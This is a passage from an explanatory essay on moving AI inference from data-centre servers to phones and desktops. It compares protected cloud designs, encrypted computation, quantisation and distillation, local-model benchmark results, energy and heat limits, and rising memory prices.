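The operators have therefore added protections of their own. Apple takes high-resolution images of the parts of each node, seals the case with a switch that detects tampering, and has an outside observer monitor the checks when the machine arrives. It has also commissioned an independent audit of how it sets up the nodes. Trail of Bits reports that Meta trusts only specific processors, so a key from a stolen or second-hand server would not be enough. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) acknowledges that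 physical attacks could still defeat the system. The system's relay is meant to stop even a successful attacker from picking out a particular person.

Graphics processors also have gaps in their protection. PPC Land reports that the fast memory on Meta's Nvidia H100 chips is unencrypted, as are the links between chips that work together on one model. Meta says that the memory is hard to reach because it sits inside the chip's package, and that the company is considering newer chips that can encrypt the links.

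### Computing on encrypted data

With homomorphic encryption, a server could compute on data without decrypting them, so the user would not need to trust the hardware. In a toy version, a phone has a server multiply 4 by 3 without revealing the 4. The phone adds a secret 50 and sends 54. The server multiplies this by 3 and returns 162, and the phone subtracts 150 (three times its secret) to get 12.

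Between multiplications, a neural network applies steps such as replacing every negative number with zero, but the server can't do this without knowing which numbers are negative. Fully homomorphic encryption approximates these steps with many additions and multiplications. Each operation adds a little random error to the encrypted numbers, and the server has to run a slow procedure to reduce the error before it makes the answer wrong.

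In *THOR* (2024), Moon and colleagues reported that one pass of BERT-base, a language model with about 110 million parameters, took about ten minutes on encrypted data using a single graphics processor. Without encryption, a pass takes a hundredth of a second or less, so encryption made it at least 60,000 times slower. Other researchers have reported shorter times for encrypted models of this size, but they still took many seconds.

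Another method, multi-party computation, splits the data into random-looking shares for several servers, which compute the answer together. No server can read the data unless it colludes with others. In *PUMA* (2023), Dong and colleagues used three servers and needed about five minutes to generate one token with a 7-billion-parameter model. An Nvidia H200 could generate up to 340 tokens per second with a model of that size, so PUMA was about 100,000 times slower. Part of the gap is because PUMA ran on ordinary processors.

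At PUMA's speed, a 500-token answer would take nearly two days. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) gives the slowness of encrypted computing as the reason Apple's servers need readable data, and in 2025 Anderson and colleagues expected such computing to remain impractical for the foreseeable future. It is more practical for simple sums, and Sattler and colleagues mention it as a way for a server to add up federated updates without reading them.

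### What users still have to trust

| Design | What the operator can read | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging alone | Each device's update | The operator not to reconstruct data from the update |
| With secure aggregation | The total for a group | The other devices in the group to be real |
| With differential privacy as well | A total with noise | The operator to add the noise, and ε to be small enough |
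| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Nothing, if the nodes work as designed | Apple's chips and certificates, and outsiders to inspect the software |
| Google's Private AI Compute, at launch | Nothing, if the servers work as designed | Google's chips and its internal checks |
| Meta's Private Processing | Nothing except web searches, if the servers work as designed | AMD's and Nvidia's chips, Cloudflare's log, and the security of the data centres |
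| Homomorphic encryption | Nothing | The mathematics and its implementation |
| Multi-party computation | Its own share of the data | The companies that hold the shares not to collude |

In every design the user also has to trust the software on the device, which reads the data before they are encrypted or masked. Apple, Google and Meta each write both the server software and the app or operating system that decides when to send a request to the servers. If a company changed the device software to send a second copy of the data to an ordinary server, the data would leak even if the protected servers worked as designed. Researchers can examine the apps and watch what phones send, but the public logs of server software would not show the change.

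## The view that the work can return to devices

Someone who runs a model on their own phone or computer does not have to trust a server operator. In 2020, Sattler and colleagues proposed bringing the model to the data, and language models of a given size have become much more capable since then. How much work can move to devices depends on how good a model an ordinary device can hold and how quickly running it drains the battery.

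### Making models smaller

Quantisation rounds the parameters so that each takes fewer bits. To reach 4 bits, a program takes a small block of parameters, divides them by a scale that turns the largest into 7, and rounds the results to whole numbers between −8 and 7. Suppose a block contains 0.82, −0.31, 0.05 and −0.70. The scale is 0.82 / 7, or about 0.117, and the program stores 7, −3, 0 and −6. To use them, the phone multiplies them by the scale and gets 0.82, −0.35, 0 and −0.70. Two of the four have changed noticeably, but a network adds up thousands of such numbers and many of the errors cancel.

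Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, tested eight models at 16, 8 and 4 bits per parameter. Going from 16 bits to 4 cut the energy per answer by a factor of 3 to 3.5, and each halving of the bits lowered accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points. On a test of graduate-level knowledge, a 14-billion-parameter model at 4 bits got 49.0% of the questions right, and a 4-billion-parameter model at 16 bits got 48.5%. The larger model takes up 7 gigabytes and the smaller one 8, so a developer with 8 gigabytes of memory gets slightly better accuracy from the larger model at 4 bits.

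The exact method of rounding to 4 bits matters less. In *Sustainability Is Not Linear*, Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues (2026) compared two common formats on a Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra. One keeps the most sensitive parts of the network at 6 bits. The other uses sample text to find the parameters that matter most, and stores those more accurately using a shared table of values. The second format used less memory but slightly more energy, probably because the phone has to rebuild the parameters from the table as it runs.

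Distillation, the teacher-student training that Apple used for its face detector, also works for language models. The small model learns from the probabilities that the large one gives to every possible next token. After "She poured the coffee into a", the teacher might give "cup" 0.60, "mug" 0.35 and "bowl" 0.05. An ordinary training text contains only one of these words, so the student would get no information about the others. The student's error is

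−Σ p × log q

where p is the teacher's probability for a word and q is the student's. If the student starts with 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, its error is 0.92. Training pushes the error towards its lowest possible value, 0.82, which the student reaches when its probabilities match the teacher's.

*EnerInfer* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) credits distillation for the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.2, which comes in a version with only 1 billion parameters, and describes that accuracy as comparable to that of larger models. This is generous, because a distilled model can copy how a larger model writes, but 1 billion parameters can store far fewer facts than 100 billion.

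Mixture-of-experts models such as Mixtral reduce memory reads and arithmetic, but not storage. Ehsani and colleagues tested OLMoE, which has about 7 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion of them per token. Of the eight models they tried, it was the second fastest and used the second least energy, but it needed more memory than an ordinary model with 3 billion parameters.

A phone can run a model too large for its memory by keeping only the most frequently used parameters in memory and reading the rest from flash storage. Zou and colleagues report that PowerInfer-2, a program that does this, ran a 47-billion-parameter model on a phone at 11.68 tokens per second.

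Developers have also found better ways to train models without making them bigger. In *LM-METER*, Wang, Chai and colleagues (2025) ran three generations of Alibaba's half-billion-parameter Qwen model on a Google Pixel 8 Pro. Across the three generations, the share of school mathematics problems the model solved rose from 17% to 42%, but its speed fell from 23 to 17 tokens per second.

### How many questions a local model can answer

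Saad-Falcon and colleagues put about a million questions to more than 20 local models, which they defined as models that use no more than 20 billion parameters per token. Half were prompts people had sent to ChatGPT, and nearly all the rest were reasoning questions, many about mathematics and science. Two exam-style tests added about 40,000 more. None of the questions had a follow-up.

For the reasoning and exam questions, a model succeeded if its answer was correct. For the chat prompts, another language model compared its answer with one from Qwen3-235B, a large model whose parameters Alibaba has published, and the local model succeeded if it won or tied. These are the results for the best single local model of each year:

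| Year | Model | Chip | Questions answered successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8×7B | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 (workstation) | 23.2% |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada (workstation) | 48.7% |
| 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B | Apple M4 Max (desktop) | 71.3% |

GPT-OSS-120B succeeded on 89% of the chat prompts, 65% of the reasoning questions, and 80% and 52% of the questions on the two exams. The overall figure is close to the plain average of these four percentages, so 12,000 questions from one exam count as much as 500,000 chat prompts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single cloud model in the comparison, averaged 80%.

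The success rate rose to 88.7% when the researchers chose the best local model for each question in hindsight, counting a question as answered if any model got it right. Part of that gain comes from luck. One of the exams offers ten options per question, and if 20 models picked at random, at least one would be right on about 88% of the questions (1 − 0.9^20). Real models don't guess at random, but somebody who asked all 20 would still have to work out which one to believe. An appendix gives the share of reasoning questions that at least one local model could solve as 63% instead of 88%, perhaps because it counts fewer models.

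The 71.3% is closer to what one person could get, but few people own the machine it requires. GPT-OSS-120B takes up 60 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, five times the memory of an iPhone 18 Pro. The researchers ran it on a Mac Studio desktop with 128 gigabytes of memory. Qwen3-4B, which fits on a phone, averaged 49.6%.

The comparison also used cloud models from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. Local models have improved too, so the share could now be higher or lower. People tend to bring harder questions to better models, and a set of old ChatGPT prompts can't capture that. The researchers also removed non-English prompts and those longer than 32,000 characters.

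Local models did worst on the hardest questions. The researchers sorted the reasoning questions by the size of model needed to solve them, and on the hardest group the success rate rose only from 3% to 5% between 2023 and 2025. They point to OpenAI research in which 77% of ChatGPT requests asked for practical guidance, information or help with writing, which small models handle fairly well. Some of these requests, such as a question about today's news, need a web search, so they have to leave the device whatever model it runs.

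### Efficiency and hybrid routing

*Intelligence per Watt* defines the measure in its title as a model's average accuracy divided by the chip's average power draw. This ratio improved 5.3-fold in two years for the best local combination of model and chip. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7.

Local chips were still less efficient than those in data centres. When both ran the same Qwen model on one question at a time, Nvidia's B200 achieved 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt as the M4 Max. Accuracy per watt does not account for time, so a chip that takes ten times as long at a tenth of the power scores ten times higher on it while using the same energy per answer. Measured by accuracy per joule, which does account for time, the B200 was 1.6 to 2.3 times as good.

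Servers gain much more from batching. An 8-billion-parameter model on the B200 used 6,449 joules per answer when it handled one question at a time, but 548 when it handled 64 together. The figures for the M4 Max imply about 15,000 joules for the same model, nearly 28 times as much as the busy server. These measurements leave out the cooling and the rest of the data centre, but including them would not come close to closing the gap. The owner of the desktop may not care, because 15,000 joules of electricity costs a fraction of a cent.

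Hybrid routing answers easy requests on the device and sends hard ones to a server. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day with 80.2 million requests. For each request, a program called a router chose either one of four small models on an M4 Max or Qwen3-235B on a server that handled 16 requests at a time. With a perfect router, 80.7% of the requests stayed local and the system used 80.4% less energy than if the large model had answered everything. With a router that was right 80% of the time, the saving was 64.3%.

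The researchers say the saving comes mainly from using smaller models, and local hardware has no efficiency advantage. An operator could therefore save even more energy by running the small models in large batches in its own data centre. The simulation is good evidence for using small models, but its energy results are not a reason to run them on devices.

The simulation also assumes that every routing mistake sends an easy request to the large model, which wastes energy but doesn't make the answer worse. A real router has to estimate how hard a request is before either model answers it, so it will sometimes leave a hard one with the small model, and the user may not notice that the answer is wrong. A cautious developer would send more requests to the server to avoid this, and so save less energy.

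Routing only partly protects privacy. If the router is right 80% of the time, about 65% of requests stay on the device (80% of the 80.7%) and the rest go to a server. Someone who asked ten questions about a medical diagnosis would send three or four of them to the server. The server might also need the earlier questions to understand a later one, so the app could send the whole conversation. Users then depend on what the server does with it, and a protected system such as Private Cloud Compute would help them more than a better router.

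The company that writes the operating system or app usually decides which requests run on the device and which go to the cloud. Mitchell (2026), in *AI's future is being split between device and cloud*, notes that Apple's system chooses where to process a request without asking the user to pick a model. Mitchell also warns that chip makers such as Intel have a commercial reason to promote local processing, since it gives the personal computer a bigger role in AI. Their claims may still be right, but they need the same scrutiny as those of companies that sell cloud computing.

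### Battery and heat

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also tested a phone, an iPhone 16 Pro with 8 gigabytes of memory, on a subset of their questions. The energy figures here are the power multiplied by the time:

| Qwen3-4B at 4 bits | Accuracy | Power | Time per answer | Energy per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 38.0% | 9.5 watts | 36.8 seconds | 350 joules |
| Apple M4 Max | 44.5% | 240 watts | 3.5 seconds | 840 joules |
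| Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 44.5% | 220 watts | 2.5 seconds | 550 joules |

The phone used the least energy, and a 15-watt-hour battery would last about 150 answers. But each answer took more than half a minute, and accuracy was 6.5 points lower for the same model at the same number of bits. The researchers blame the way Apple's software rounds the parameters and the phone's small memory. They don't describe how the phone behaved as it warmed up, although heat considerably slowed the same model of phone in Tummalapalli and colleagues' test.

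Ehsani and colleagues measured eight models with between half a billion and 9 billion parameters on the Galaxy S25 Ultra. Each model summarised a short text in up to 100 tokens, 30 times in each format. The phone cooled for 200 seconds after each run, so the results are close to the best case. The smallest model used about 50 joules per summary and the largest more than 300. Models with 8 or 9 billion parameters took well over ten seconds. The researchers concluded that about 3 billion parameters is the practical limit for an assistant that has to respond while someone waits. Cheaper phones could not run the models reliably.

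The largest model used 300 joules for 100 tokens, or about 3 joules per token. At that rate, a 500-token answer would use 1,500 joules and a full battery would last for 36 answers. The estimate from memory reads alone, for a slightly smaller model, was nearly 200 answers. However, Ehsani and colleagues ran everything on the phone's main processor, and the phone's AI processor would have used less energy.

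Zou and colleagues, most of whom work at Huawei, ran language models on a phone's AI processor. When the phone polished text with a local model, it drew at least 38% more power than when it sent the text to a server. They then slowed down the AI processor and the memory, which cut the combined power use of these two parts by 44%. The phone still produced more than 10 tokens per second, about twice as fast as people read. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, running 20% slower produced 40% more tokens per joule.

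Slowing the model down saves energy without reducing accuracy, but the saving was at most 11% of the energy the whole device used. It also works only when a person is reading the output as it appears. If a model reasons for thousands of tokens before it answers, slowing it down makes the user wait longer.

Heat limits how much a phone can compute even when its battery is full. Zou and colleagues say that the back of a phone should stay below 42°C for the user's comfort, and that back-to-back requests can raise its temperature continuously. Their system predicts the temperature a short time ahead and slows the chip before the case gets too hot. Ehsani and colleagues suggest that an assistant could switch to a smaller model instead, though its answers would then get worse as the phone got warmer.

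Ehsani and colleagues cite a study by Nguyen and colleagues which found that, in most cases, fetching text from a remote model used less of the device's energy than generating similar text locally. People who run models on their phones therefore usually give up some battery life for privacy or offline use.

### What phones do themselves and what they send away

Phones already do many smaller jobs without a server. iPhones find faces in the photo library, and Google's keyboard predicts the next word. According to *Bringing AI to the Edge* in Communications of the ACM, Apple's on-phone language model for Apple Intelligence has roughly 3 billion parameters, the size Ehsani and colleagues found practical. At 4 bits per parameter, it would need about 1.5 gigabytes. Zou and colleagues say that phone makers increasingly run specific tasks, such as polishing text, on the device, but that most assistants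 still send heavy work to the cloud.

iPhones and Pixels send some of that work to protected servers that Apple and Google run. For Pixels, this includes summarising some recordings, so even fairly short tasks may leave the phone when they need a better model.

Other edge devices are simpler because they do only one thing. *Bringing AI to the Edge* describes a gateway that the American rail company Amtrak planned to install over its tracks. As a train passes at up to 125 miles per hour, 97 cameras photograph it, and graphics processors beside the track check the images for damage and alert staff in less than a minute. Trackside processing suits this task because the model only has to recognise faults in railway carriages, the machine has mains power, and uploading thousands of high-resolution photographs per train would be slow.

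### The lag of personal hardware

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, estimated in July 2026 that personal hardware trails data centres by years. Figures for memory bandwidth, which limits how fast a model can generate text, support his estimate. The M4 Max in Apple's 2025 desktop can read memory at 546 gigabytes per second, compared with 1,555 for Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, so the desktop was more than five years behind on this measure. The iPhone 18 Pro probably reads about 115 gigabytes per second, which is less than each chip on Nvidia's K80, a data-centre card from 2014.

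The lag is much smaller for memory size. The desktop has 128 gigabytes and a B200 has 192, although an operator can link many B200s together. Mixture-of-experts models suit desktops well because they need a lot of memory but read only a small part of it for each token.

A device that is ten years behind can still take over a task whose demands stay the same. In 2013, Google's server-sized speech network, with 49.3 million parameters, was too slow for a phone. It needs about 5 billion multiplications per second of speech, which nearly any phone can now manage. Face recognition and speech transcription have largely become fixed tasks like this, because a device only has to do them well enough to satisfy people. For open-ended work, people compare their device with the best model they have access to, which also keeps improving.

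The lag matters most for agents. An agent is a program in which a model works through a task in many steps, for example by searching files, running code and correcting mistakes. If a task took 100,000 generated tokens, a phone running at 17 tokens per second would need 98 minutes, and the memory reads alone would use more than a full battery. On a long task, the key-value cache, which keeps track of what the agent has read, could also fill the phone's memory by itself.

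Small differences in accuracy also add up over many steps. If nothing corrects its errors, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish a 50-step task 61% of the time, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time would finish it 8% of the time. Real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, so the gap is usually smaller, but a model that does almost as well on single questions can do much worse on long tasks. In an online summary of their work, Saad-Falcon and colleagues say that local models trail the best cloud models by up to 45 percentage points on agent tasks and long documents, though they had not tested such tasks themselves and left them for future work.

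The revised version of *Intelligence per Watt* adds a small test of agents on 165 general assistant tasks and 80 command-line tasks. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran the same models on the M4 Max desktop and on a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips. MiniMax-M2.5, the best local model, completed 37.5% of the command-line tasks on the desktop and 39.7% on the server. On the assistant tasks, it completed 14.2% on the desktop and 16.4% on the server. The desktop took about 11 times as long and used two to three times as much energy.

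The test, which the researchers call a sanity check, shows that a model loses little accuracy when it is moved from a server to a desktop. It doesn't measure the gap between local models and the best cloud models, because it includes none of the leading companies' closed models.

Agents also provide one of the better arguments for local computing. Mitchell points out that a chatbot answers a few questions a day, while an agent may read documents and run searches all day, so paying a cloud company for every step could become expensive. A plugged-in desktop can run the agent overnight, when it matters little that the work takes 11 times as long. Shishir Patil, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives another reason in *Bringing AI to the Edge*. A server can't easily share a model adapted to one user, and that user would have to pay to keep it ready even when idle.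 Running such a model on the user's own device wastes much less.

### Dearer memory

Running better models on phones requires more memory, which has become scarce because data centres are buying so much of it. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) covers the December forecast from the market research firm IDC. Supply agreements and AI orders take up about half of the available capacity for memory and flash storage. IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise 28.7% in 2026 and a further 16.5% in 2027, to $682. It expects shipments to fall from 1.27 billion phones in 2025 to 953 million in 2027.

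Shipments of the cheapest phones are falling fastest. IDC expects shipments of phones priced below $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. It expects iPhone shipments to fall only 2.8% in 2027, and Android shipments to fall 15.8% after a drop of 21.4% the year before. People who put off buying a new phone will keep older ones with less memory. This makes it even harder to build a feature that works on everyone's phone, the problem Facebook's engineers described.

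Scarce memory also favours sharing. A model with 7 billion parameters at 4 bits takes up 3.5 gigabytes on every phone that runs it, or 3.5 million gigabytes across a million phones, and most of those phones use it for a few minutes a day. A server needs one copy for everyone in a batch, plus a smaller amount of memory for each person's conversation. As long as memory is the bottleneck, a gigabyte can serve more people in a data centre than on a phone.

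IDC's figures are forecasts and have changed quickly. In August, Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026), in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*, expected a larger fall for 2026 than the 14% that IDC gave in December, but IDC has since cut its forecast for 2027 by 72 million phones. It expects no relief until the second half of 2028, and new memory factories will probably supply AI servers first. Saad-Falcon and colleagues, who found that the memory of personal machines had grown 126-fold since 2012, acknowledge that higher memory prices could slow the arrival of larger local models.

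### Measuring how much work can move

The most useful figure would be the share of people's real requests that the devices they already own can handle as well as the best server model of the day. Existing studies each measure part of this. Saad-Falcon and colleagues used real questions, but their main result needed a desktop with 128 gigabytes of memory. Ehsani and colleagues tested only one short task, though they ran it on a phone that people carry.

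Researchers could recruit volunteers with cheap and expensive phones, old and new, and run each of their requests on both the phone and the best available server model. The requests would have to include follow-up questions and long agent tasks. The volunteers would compare the two answers without knowing which came from the phone. A request would count as movable to the phone only if the phone's answer was at least as good, arrived within a time the volunteer would accept, and left enough battery for the rest of the day.

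The study should report results per person as well as per request. If 70% of requests could stay on the phone but nearly everyone had a few each day that could not, almost every user would still be sending data to a server. The study should also use a router that decides before it sees either answer, and count how often it picks a model that gets the request wrong. Repeating the study every year with the newest models on both sides would show whether devices are catching up with what people ask for.

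Volunteers would probably hold back their most private requests, the ones they have most reason to keep on the device. Researchers could reduce this problem by running the comparison on the phone and collecting only the scores, but the server model would still have to receive the request.
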